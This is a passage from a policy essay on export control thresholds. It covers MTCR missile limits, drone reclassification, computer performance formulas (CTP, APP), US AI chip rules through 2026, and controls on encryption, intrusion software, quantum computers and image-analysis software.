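Manufacturers have also designed and marketed missiles with the limits in mind. For years India and Russia gave the range of BrahMos, their jointly built supersonic cruise missile, as 290 km. BrahMos carries a warhead of no more than about 300 kg, so a range of 300 km would have made it a Category II item, while 290 km kept it out of Item 19. India joined the MTCR in June 2016, and in March 2017 the partners tested a version with a range of about 450 km. This suggests the rules had limited the earlier figure more than the engineering had.

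Russia's Iskander-E is the export version of a ballistic missile that the Russian army uses at much longer ranges. The seller quotes a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just under the limits of 300 km and 500 kg. The trade-off clause is less useful here than it was with the M-11, because the Iskander-E has no surplus payload to exchange for range. On the quoted figures, it would fly slightly less than 280 km with 500 kg, so it is outside Category I. If a buyer fitted a much lighter warhead, the missile might still pass 300 km, which would put it in Category II.

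These missiles technically comply with the Category I limit, and the limit has had some effect if the buyer actually gets a shorter-range weapon. But a 290 km missile can hit almost anything that a 300 km missile can. The benefit depends on how much range the seller would otherwise have supplied and how hard it is for the buyer to add that range back.

Governments have also used the MTCR's figures as a guide to what a country may build for itself. In 1979, in return for American parts and technology, South Korea promised the United States not to develop missiles with ranges above 180 km, then considered the most it needed for its defence. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington agreed to 300 km in 2001 to bring South Korea into the regime. In 2012, although the limit in the MTCR's Annex had not changed, Washington agreed to 800 km with a payload of 500 kg, enough to reach all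 of North Korea.

### Iraq's 150 km limit

The MTCR has no inspectors, but the United Nations once used inspectors to enforce a missile limit on Iraq. Security Council Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up all ballistic missiles with a range greater than 150 km. Unlike the MTCR's rule, this limit covered possession rather than exports and set no payload threshold.

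Iraq kept developing missiles that it said were within the limit. On 27 January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that one of them, the liquid-fuelled Al Samoud 2, had flown as far as 183 km in tests. He also said that Iraq had widened the missile's body to 760 mm, although the inspectors had instructed it in 1994 to stay below 600 mm. Diameter was a proxy for range, since a wider missile holds more propellant, and inspectors could measure it without waiting for a test flight.

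Iraqi officials replied that the test missiles had flown without their full load of guidance equipment and warheads, and that the finished weapon would stay within the limit. This was a legitimate argument, because the resolution did not specify a payload. Blix asked a panel of international missile experts to assess the design. In February they concluded unanimously, from data Iraq had supplied, that both versions of the Al Samoud 2 could exceed 150 km. They needed clearer data to judge a second missile, the Al Fatah, which had flown 161 km.

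Iraq began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles under supervision on 1 March and had destroyed about 70 by the time the inspectors left, shortly before the American-led invasion. Outside experts had the design data and test records, inspectors could visit the factory, and missiles were destroyed because of the limit. That access depended on Iraq's earlier defeat, a binding resolution and the threat of war.

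### Drones and the 1987 definition

The founders listed reconnaissance drones in Item 1 alongside cruise missiles. Three decades later, large surveillance drones such as the American Reaper and Global Hawk far exceeded both limits, so they counted as Category I items even though, unlike cruise missiles, they return after each mission.

The United States raised the issue in a paper to the members in 2017 and made a formal proposal in March 2018. The proposal would have added speed as a third parameter. Drones below a certain maximum speed would have moved to Category II treatment, while faster drones and all cruise missiles would have stayed in Category I. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that the Annex lacked a method for determining a drone's speed and a definition of "cruise missile". The definition was necessary because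 a slow drone on a one-way flight is in effect a missile, so speed alone does not separate drones from cruise missiles.

The speed threshold was 800 km/h. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) defines the speed to be measured as the highest at which the aircraft may safely operate, in a standard atmosphere with no wind. Christopher Ford was the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, and his paper is the fullest official case for the change.

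Ford argued that slow, non-stealthy drones were a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon, and that refusing to sell them had not stopped anyone from getting them. Suppliers outside the MTCR, above all China, were free to sell them. They took the market and asked fewer questions about what buyers would do, so the rule had begun to harm nonproliferation. More generally, he wrote, rules based on fixed technological parameters go out of date, however wise they were at first. His department was trying instead to define irresponsible behaviour in cyberspace by its effects. Rules based on effects stay relevant for longer, but a licensing officer cannot measure effects before the export.

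The members discussed the proposal at five meetings of technical experts, two policy meetings and two plenaries, and the United States revised it several times. Many members supported it, but they did not reach consensus. Ford complained that some were stalling, and pointedly referred to "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", presumably Russia. The consensus requirement that had protected the 1987 numbers from being weakened also kept the members from adjusting them.

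### From missiles to aircraft

On 24 July 2020 the United States went ahead alone, announcing that it would treat selected Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as if they were in Category II. It left the Annex unchanged. Ford argued that the presumption of denial could legally be overcome, just as prosecutors can overcome the presumption of innocence with evidence. The United States had decided that the presumption "will be overcome" for slow drones. Officials would still examine every sale and refuse to export the factories.

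The comparison with the presumption of innocence is weaker than it looks, because a prosecutor has to overcome that presumption for each defendant, whereas the new policy overcame the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of aircraft. The guidelines also allow Category I exports only "on rare occasions", which is hard to reconcile with a policy designed to make sales more frequent.

Critics said much the same at the time. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports that they mainly feared other producers would reinterpret the rules in their own favour, since compliance is voluntary. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, also doubted the commercial argument. She said buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, which the Category I rules do not cover. Senator Bob Menendez warned that the policy would give deadly weapons to governments that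 abuse human rights. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to which Washington had refused to sell large armed drones, stood to benefit.

President Biden kept the policy. Then, on 15 September 2025, the second Trump administration dropped the speed distinction and announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, case by case under the general American policy on arms sales, in which proliferation is one factor among several. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the change could open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. An American official told Reuters that the change would make the United States the leading supplier of drones "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

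Turkey is a poor example for the claim that the MTCR handicaps its own members. It has belonged to the regime since 1997, and its best-known export, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than 500 kg. The TB2's success supports Stohl's view that much of the market was already outside Category I. China is a better example for the reformers because it never joined, although it promised to follow the guidelines.

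The change is more dangerous if buyers can turn large drones into cruise missiles. Experts have worried about such conversions for at least 25 years. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the RAND Corporation played down the risk in reports in 2014 and 2018, and that it is unclear whether any country has tried one.

The precedent set by looser rules for drones may matter more than the drones themselves. The former American official Vann Van Diepen warned in February 2018 that such rules could later justify looser rules for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, because armies use those in ordinary warfare too. Some reformers now make this argument. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a discussion at a Washington think tank nine days after the announcement, Tom Karako welcomed the decision to treat drones as aircraft and called the 2020 policy a "halfway house".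 He said that precision guidance has made missiles useful without nuclear warheads, and that allies who can defend themselves with conventional missiles have less reason to want nuclear ones. He would remove whatever prevents the United States from supplying those allies in quantity, and he praised a bill in Congress that would abolish the strong presumption of denial.

Karako answers the charge of recklessness by saying that American fighter exports are already subject to rules on human rights, security and end use. This is a fair point about American sales, but it is little help in predicting what other governments will do once the United States, which proposed the MTCR, has decided that a listed item need not be treated as the regime prescribes.

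### The record since 1987

The regime's clearest success was stopping the Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km that Argentina described as a space launcher. American intelligence revealed in July 1988 that the aim was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Argentina cancelled the project in 1990, which Bowen attributes largely to the members' embargo and American diplomatic pressure.

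The Condor missile made progress after the MTCR came into force, with help from companies in Western Europe. Some of these companies were in member countries that did not enforce the rules, and others were in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined. The Condor's 800 km range was clearly above the limit, but members had trouble applying the rest of the list. In January 1989 a Pentagon official said he had been trying for two years to get the Commerce Department to control the mixers used for rocket propellant. When members later compared their national lists, they found that they did not all control the same items. They had also never defined the "production facilities" whose export they had forbidden.

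Other programmes also slowed or stopped. Brazil's space launcher programme almost stopped for lack of foreign technology, and Taiwan and South Korea suspended theirs. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles, partly to improve their chances of joining the regime. In some cases the regime was only partly responsible. South Africa gave up its launcher under pressure from Washington, but it had also concluded that the rocket could not compete commercially.

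Despite the limits, North Korea, Iran, India and Pakistan have all deployed missiles with ranges of more than 1,000 km, as the Arms Control Association notes, and have begun to sell as well as buy. India started early enough to obtain Western technology before the controls existed. Pakistan had help from China. North Korea, which was already under a broad embargo and needed the money, sold Scuds and the means to make them to Iran and Syria, and American sanctions did not deter it. Membership in the control regime did not reliably prevent transfers either. Russia joined in 1995, but in January 1997 it emerged that plans and components for a 2,000 km missile had gone from Russia to Iran, though Moscow denied any involvement.

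These four countries got their missiles because they found suppliers who were outside the rules or willing to break them. The missiles exceed the range limit several times over, so a limit of 200 or 400 km would have made little difference. The precise numbers mattered in cases close to the line, such as the M-11 and BrahMos, because they gave governments a definite limit to argue about and sellers one to design around.

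Bowen judges that the MTCR dramatically slowed the spread of missiles in its first ten years, and that India would have been much further ahead without it. A panel led by Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, was more cautious in 1996. It called the regime a positive influence but thought that American intelligence analysts had relied on it too heavily in their forecasts. Both views rest on a guess about how fast missile programmes would have moved if their engineers could have bought what they wanted, and that guess is especially uncertain for India because of its long head start.

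## How computing power was given a number

The missile limits restrict some harmless items, such as weather rockets, but few people buy those. Fast computers are a harder case because nuclear weapons designers want the same machines as weather services and climate researchers, and are a tiny share of the customers. A government that controls computers therefore mostly refuses or delays ordinary trade. The industry also keeps bringing out faster machines.

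### What a fast computer adds

Computers are also less closely tied to weapons than missiles are. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a briefing for the US Congress, that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and that many experts think an ordinary commercial computer is now enough to design a nuclear weapon. Faster computers help a country make its later weapons smaller and more efficient, so that, for example, one missile can carry several warheads.

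Designers can also simulate nuclear explosions on a fast computer, but the simulations need codes and data that come partly from real tests. The few countries that have tested a bomb guard the results closely. A supercomputer is little help in simulating a bomb unless a country has test data, in which case simulations can replace some of its tests and make its programme easier to hide.

The same computer is more dangerous in some countries than in others, and no measurement of the computer can show this, so the United States set different thresholds for different destinations. The General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (2000) describes the system that began in January 1996, which measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Buyers in Western Europe and Japan, the main members of tier 1, needed no licence. For tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa,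 Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, the threshold was 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had thresholds of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, were essentially banned.

Tier 3's two thresholds combined a technical test with a judgement about the buyer, much as the MTCR did after 1993. The US government abolished the double threshold in August 2000 and set a single threshold of 28,000 MTOPS for the whole tier.

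### Composite Theoretical Performance

The MTOPS figure came from a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which governments used from the early 1990s. It starts with a single arithmetic unit, the part of a processor that adds and multiplies. The assessor works out how many operations the unit can complete per second and then adjusts for word length, which is the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Longer numbers are more precise, so an operation on them counts for more. The adjustment is

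L = 1/3 + WL / 96

where WL is the word length in bits. An operation on 64-bit numbers counts in full, a 32-bit operation counts as two thirds, and a 16-bit operation as one half. The assessor repeats the calculation for every word length the unit supports and keeps the highest score.

The assessor then adds up the units, counting the fastest in full and discounting the rest according to how closely they are connected. Units that share memory count at 75 percent. Units linked only by data channels start at 75 percent and fall to 30 percent beyond the 256th, with a further reduction if the channels are slow.

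CTP inflated some computers' scores more than others. An export limit only needs a formula that ranks computers in the right order, so if CTP had doubled every score, governments could have doubled the threshold and controlled the same machines.

CTP counts a 16-bit operation as half of a 64-bit operation. A processor that can do four 16-bit operations in the time it takes to do one 64-bit operation therefore gets twice the rating that its 64-bit arithmetic would earn. By the early 2000s, makers of ordinary microprocessors had added circuits for such short operations, to handle sound and video. These circuits are of little help in scientific work, which needs long numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the US Commerce Department office that writes dual-use export rules, found that CTP overstated the scientific ability of such systems by as much as a factor of two.

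CTP also arguably underrated vector supercomputers. An ordinary, or scalar, processor applies each instruction to one pair of numbers, while a vector processor applies it to a whole row of pairs. Vector processors therefore suit physical simulations, which repeat the same calculation at thousands of points. The Bureau considered vector machines far more important to national security than systems made of off-the-shelf chips, but the two could have the same CTP score.

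According to GAO, the score depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how long the machine took to fetch data from memory and how fast its parts could exchange data. American officials, academics and company engineers met in December 1997 to compare MTOPS scores with the performance of delivered machines. They found variations of a factor of two and expected these to grow.

### How Washington justified 28,000

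Since 1997, US law has required the President to send Congress a report before raising the computer threshold for tier 3. The report must cover how easily buyers can get such machines from other countries, every potential military use at the new level, and how those uses would affect US security.

The 28,000 MTOPS threshold came from the first of these subjects. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn and, early in 2001, widely available eight-processor computers scoring 26,000. The administration believed that nobody could control machines sold so widely, so it set the threshold slightly above their expected score.

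GAO found the rest of the justification inadequate. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report mentioned only 22. Forty-seven of the 172 were most relevant to the change because they ran on machines between the old civilian threshold of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. Defense officials said they had no resources for their own review and had taken three of the study's ten categories.

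The report to Congress also stated that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries could not put such computers to effective military use. Its source on this subject was the 1998 study, but the US government had given few answers to that study's questions about which countries could do so. The administration took this lack of information as a sign that most could not.

A full count of applications would not have produced the right threshold either. The study warned that MTOPS was only a rough guide to what a given problem needed. An application that ran on a 25,000 MTOPS machine might also run on a slower one, or fail on a faster one with a different design. The needs of a weapons laboratory did not provide a natural threshold for computers, whereas a bomb's weight and the distance to a target did for missiles.

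The computer limit instead tracked what shops would soon be selling. There is good reason for this, because controlling a machine that anyone can buy elsewhere costs exporters money and stops nobody from getting one. But a threshold set this way reflects what governments think they can control, so raising it does not mean the newly decontrolled machines have become safer.

GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for alternatives. The Commerce and Defense departments generally agreed with GAO's findings about MTOPS but rejected the panel, saying they were already reviewing the matter. GAO asked both departments for evidence of the review and received none.

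### Clusters

A buyer who could not get one large computer could connect many small ones, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. Software divides a problem among the computers, which work on the pieces at the same time and exchange results over a network. By May 1999, advisers to the Commerce Department knew of clusters, built from readily available parts, that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the President set the following year.

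Buyers can link computers into clusters and combine their computing power, at least for problems that can be divided into pieces. A list that controls individual computers therefore misses the capability that a buyer assembles after delivery. Missile controls do not have this problem, because four missiles with a range of 250 km cannot be combined to hit a target 1,000 km away. In February 2000 analysts at Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

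Officials at Los Alamos, another of the weapons laboratories, told GAO that people all over the world, including in China and India, knew how to build clusters, but that running them was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, the staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data around by hand. The export limit could still slow down a buyer who had to use a cluster, although GAO was right that it could not keep the buyer below 28,000 MTOPS. One Indian computer centre was already advertising a system based on clustered workstations while on the American list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes.

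Commerce's advisers examined three replacements for MTOPS. According to GAO, none would have solved the problem, because each still measured individual computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Many office machines therefore exceeded the level at which a civilian buyer in Russia had needed a licence in 1996.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

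In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed on a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the United States adopted on 24 April 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers (the format scientific programs use) of 64 bits or more, so a processor that cannot handle such numbers scores zero.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find how many of these operations each processor can do in one clock cycle (FPO), and multiply by its clock frequency (F) to get its rate, R = FPO × F.
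2. Multiply the rate by a weight, W, of 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other.
3. Add up the results for all the processors: APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second.

For example, a computer might have 1,000 ordinary processors that each do 4 operations per cycle and run at 2.5 GHz, or 2.5 billion cycles per second. Each processor does 10 billion operations per second, so together they do 10 trillion. With the weight of 0.3, the computer has an APP of 3 WT. With vector processors of the same speed, it would have an APP of 9 WT. A machine would exceed the 2006 threshold of 0.75 WT with 251 of the ordinary processors or 84 of the vector ones.

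The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the 0.9 weight for vector machines after looking at how they performed on certain applications and on a standard benchmark. It described 0.3, the weight for other machines, as "a rough approximation" of how they compared with vector machines over a representative range of programs. Because the two weights stand in for all the differences in memory and design, a well-designed ordinary machine and a poor one can get the same score. The Bureau had considered measuring memory and connection speeds directly, or just counting processors. But every proposal since 1999 had either raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to hand over more confidential data.

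The technical notes have the same purpose as the MTCR's rules on fuel and wind. The assessor uses each processor's highest theoretical rate, whatever speed it reaches in practice. If the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure that the machine can do several operations at once, the assessor has to assume that it can, so an exaggerated claim can raise the computer's official score.

Under a note on networks, assessors add up processors that share memory or that specially designed hardware connects, but not processors linked by an ordinary local network or by software. If the 1,000 ordinary processors in the example were in 500 two-processor computers on an office network, each computer would have an APP of 0.006 WT, or 1/125 of the 2006 limit. The cluster as a whole would have no official score.

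The Bureau took account of the Chinese clusters already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers when it set the level at 0.75 WT. It aimed to keep control of custom-built supercomputers, which only a few companies could make, and deliberately gave up control of systems made from common parts. Some restrictions on clusters remained. The control list covered equipment specially designed to connect computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, and an exporter could not use the main licence exemption for computer parts if it knew the buyer would use them to exceed the country's limit.

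The new formula made little practical difference because the old control already affected almost no one who sold computers. The Bureau expected licence applications for these computers to fall by about 90 percent over the next six months, which meant six fewer applications.

### The thresholds by date

The CTP limit reached 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 and was still at that level when APP replaced CTP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2003) brought the changes members agreed to that December into American law a year later. In December 2009, members agreed to raise the APP limit, and the Bureau implemented the increase in a 2011 rule. The Bureau raised the limit again in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012).

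| In force in the United States | Threshold | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers (tier 3) | GAO |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS (tier 3) | GAO |
| Until April 2006 (agreed 2002) | 190,000 MTOPS | Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006 rule |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006 rule |
| 2011 | 1.5 WT | Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012 rule, as the earlier level |
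| July 2012 | 3.0 WT | Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012 rule |

The members have since raised the limit further, to 29 WT in the late 2010s and to 70 WT in more recent editions. The 1,000-processor computer in the example would have needed a licence for tier 3 in 2006. It would not have been controlled in July 2012, because the entry then covered only machines that exceeded 3.0 WT, and today it would be far below the limit even with vector processors.

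The United States was still using APP to set its limits for computers when it raised them in 2011 and 2012. Some accounts state that it abandoned APP in November 2007, but they appear to be based on a misreading of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2006 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2007). That rule deleted the last references to CTP and MTOPS from the American rules. Those references concerned microprocessors, which have their own category on the list, and the rule gave them new limits in billions of operations per second. It did not amend the category for computers, where APP had already replaced CTP.

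Both increases lagged behind the market. The Bureau justified the 3.0 WT limit by pointing to eight-core processors that two leading manufacturers had announced in the spring of 2010. The Wassenaar members agreed on the change in December 2011, the President sent his report to Congress in March 2012, and the new limit took effect in July, more than two years after the announcements. Congress could have shortened the process, but in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep the special rules for fast computers.

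Frequent changes to the rules also left some figures out of date. One American rule exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a requirement to notify Congress about certain sales to countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. The control threshold rose several times, but nobody updated the exemption. By the time the Bureau of Industry and Security removed it in 2006, every controlled computer was faster than 500 MTOPS. The lowest level in the rules, which applied to the same countries, was 6 MTOPS, about the performance of a 1980s Intel 386 processor.

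### American chip limits since 2022

Training a modern AI model mostly involves multiplying numbers of 16 bits or fewer. APP does not count these operations, so it is a poor measure of an AI chip. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic would score zero however good it was at training models. In 2022 the United States began to control AI chips with its own parameters. These are national rules, not part of the Wassenaar list, but they also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

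The Bureau's rule of 7 October 2022 restricted exports to China of chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length of each operation in bits. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The rule covered the A100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because it performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

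Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score as the A100 and a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold a version of its newer H100 chip with a slower connection, called the H800. The slower connections were a disadvantage when thousands of chips had to train one model together, but each chip could still calculate as fast as the original.

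In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection speed and introduced two parameters, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is the old score under a new name, with more detailed rules for calculating it. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and the assessor uses the word length that gives the highest score. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made with advanced manufacturing processes.

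Density was an answer to clustering. A buyer could otherwise have bought a larger number of small chips, each below 4,800, and combined them into an equally powerful system. For data-centre chips, the 2023 limits were:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Licence, or an exemption after advance notice |
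| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Licence, or an exemption after advance notice |

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay under these limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of 2,368. Dividing that by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. The chip was 32 below the 2,400 threshold in the third row and 0.3 below the density threshold in the fourth row. Nvidia also made a version of its RTX 4090 gaming graphics card for China. The original was slightly above 4,800, and the Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, was slightly below.

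Like BrahMos and the Iskander-E, the H20 was kept under an export limit, but its buyers gave up less than they would appear to from the two parameters in the rule. Neither parameter measures how fast a chip can read its own memory, and the H20 did this faster than the standard H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Nvidia had cut the performance that the rule measured and kept or improved what it did not measure. A missile maker mostly lacks this option because it has to give up actual range or payload.

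In January 2025 the Bureau also tried a limit on AI models themselves, based on the computation used to train them. In April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, then announced that summer that it would grant such licences. In January 2026 the Bureau changed its chip policy again. Exporters still needed a licence, but the Bureau would now consider exports to China case by case if a chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to further conditions.

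The rules finally limited memory speed, but the new ceiling on processing was more than four times the level that had triggered a licence in 2023. Nvidia's H200 fell under both limits, as did AMD's MI325X, whose processing score is about 20,900. As with the 28,000 MTOPS limit of 2000, the government had set the ceiling just above the score of a product it was willing to let companies sell. These were the rules as of January 2026, and later amendments may have changed them.

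## Controls on software, quantum computers and AI models

Most software on control lists is there because of the hardware it is used with. For example, a program that runs a missile factory needs a licence because the factory does. A few entries control software or algorithms in their own right, and these are the closest precedents for a control on AI models. Regulators could not define these entries by range or payload, as they do for missiles, so they tried other criteria, including the length of a secret key, a description of what a program does, and the amount of computation used to make it.

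### Encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits. Someone without the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. Governments long treated strong encryption as a military good because their intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading other countries' messages.

In December 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed on a key-length limit for encryption. Entry 5A002 applies to symmetric encryption, in which the sender and receiver share one key, if the key length is "in excess of 56 bits". The limits for other kinds of encryption are higher because attackers have shortcuts against them. The entry treats 512 bits for methods that depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and 112 bits for methods based on elliptic curves, as equivalent to 56 bits.

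Key length is close to an ideal parameter. It is part of the design and listed in the manual, and engineers will not disagree about it. If the algorithm is sound, key length also directly indicates how much work an attacker faces. No single design feature of an AI model is as closely tied to what the model can do.

The choice of 56 bits had more to do with what codebreakers could do. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, used keys of that length. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one of these keys in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost about $250,000. Five months later the Wassenaar members lifted export controls on encryption of that strength, which a small organisation could by then break.

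Ordinary encryption today has keys of 128 bits or more. A 128-bit key has 2⁷² (nearly 5 billion trillion) times as many possible values as a 56-bit key. Every new phone and web browser is therefore far above the limit, and companies can sell them abroad only because of the entry's exemptions. The most important exemption covers mass-market products whose encryption customers cannot easily change. In 1998 it covered only keys of up to 64 bits, but the members removed that ceiling in 2000. The entry also excludes encryption that only proves who sent a message, bank cards, and many products whose main purpose is unrelated to computing or communications.

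Governments raised the limit for ordinary computers when the machines outgrew it. For encryption, they kept the 56-bit limit and widened the exemptions, so the limit has lasted more than 25 years but matters less and less. The surrounding text still changes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) revised the encryption entry along with 21 others. For newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, the members named the mathematical problems on which the algorithms rely instead of setting a key length.

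### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls on tools for breaking into computers, after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The members defined the software by what it does, because its size and speed don't indicate how dangerous it is. Under their definition, "intrusion software" avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of a program to run instructions supplied from outside. The definition excludes debugging tools, copy protection and software that owners install to trace a lost device.

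The members listed the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself off the list because defenders have to share samples of malicious code with each other.

The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused most of the problems. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product often has to show the manufacturer how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation can fall under the control. Under the draft US rule of May 2015, a researcher in Boston might have needed an export licence to send such an explanation to a company in Munich.

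The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) records that the draft drew almost 300 comments. Many said the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the tools governments wanted to control. Others objected to the number of licences that ordinary security work would require, or warned that the control on technology could cripple research. Because the fault lay in the text the members had agreed, the United States went back to renegotiate that text rather than amend its own draft.

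In December 2017 the members published revised wording that replaced the general reference to operating intrusion software with "command and control", a narrower term for how an attacker directs it. They also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only deliver basic software updates. The United States brought the controls into force in early 2022, about eight years after the original agreement.

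Even the better wording does not distinguish spyware companies from penetration testers, who break into clients' networks with permission to test their security, because both may use the same tools. The American rule separates them with a licence exception, which permits exports to most countries but restricts sales to many governments. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's authorisation. The entry began as a technical description, but it now depends on what the buyer intends to do, as a catch-all control does.

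The rule was expected to affect few exporters. The Bureau counted 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing entries that the rule amended, of which 120, worth about $1.9 million, would need a licence. The Bureau had no shipment records for the new entries.

A red line on AI systems that can attack computers without human help would face the same difficulty. Finding flaws in a network takes much the same ability whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them. The drafters would have to either let the line cover defensive tools too or add a test of authorisation, which would make it a line on use rather than capability.

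### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 rather than one or the other. A sufficiently large and reliable one could break much of the encryption that protects internet traffic. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers to its control list under entry 4A906, which sets limits on the number of qubits and the error rate together.

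The number of qubits matters because it determines whether an ordinary computer could do the same job. To fully simulate *n* qubits, an ordinary computer has to store 2ⁿ numbers. At 16 bytes per number, 34 qubits take about 275 gigabytes, which fits in one large server. Fifty qubits take about 18 million gigabytes.

But qubits are fragile, and every operation on them may go wrong. If *e* is the chance of an error in one operation and a program has *G* operations, the chance of finishing without any error is roughly

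P = (1 − e)ᴳ

For a program with 5,000 operations, the results are:

| Chance of an error in each operation | Chance that the whole program runs without error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 7 billion trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61 percent |

If each run has a 0.7 percent chance of success, a user can repeat the program until some runs give correct answers. At one error in 100 operations, the machine cannot run this program, however many qubits it has. A limit on qubits alone would therefore restrict large machines that make too many errors to be useful, while a limit on error rates alone would restrict small, accurate machines that a server can simulate. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single error spoils the result, which is too pessimistic for some programs.

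Entry 4A906 controls quantum computers on a sliding scale. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits meets the entry only if its error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. For 100 to 199 qubits the limit is 1 in 1,000, and it loosens further as the number of qubits rises. A machine with 2,000 or more qubits meets the entry whatever its error rate. This scale makes sense because a larger machine can use some of its qubits to correct errors in the others. The assessor counts only qubits that are working, connected and fully controlled, and measures the error rate on one standard two-qubit operation. Governments have said little in public about why they chose these steps.

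How the limits spread is as relevant to AI as the limits themselves. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), several partner countries had already adopted consistent controls, but the multilateral regime had not. That regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, needs consensus, and Russia is a member. The Bureau therefore created a licence exception for countries with equivalent technical controls in their own laws, and it can add countries as they pass such laws. A government that adopts the same limits gets easier trade. Applications for most other countries go through case-by-case review, with a presumption of denial for a group that includes China and Russia.

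The Bureau was less strict about sharing knowledge with foreign employees. Sharing controlled knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States normally counts as an export to that person's country. But the Bureau issued a general licence that lets companies share quantum technology even with employees from China, if the companies report each year and meet certain other conditions.

### Software for satellite images

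The United States wrote its first control for an AI application in January 2020. In late 2018 the Bureau had worried the industry by asking for comments on possible controls across whole fields of AI, including neural networks and computer vision. The 2020 entry is much narrower. It covers software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model that recognises patterns in images, to analyse satellite pictures and three-dimensional scans.

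The software has to do four things to meet the entry. It must:

- give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle;
- adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation;
- train the network on them;
- use the trained network to find more such objects by matching their rotational patterns.

Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

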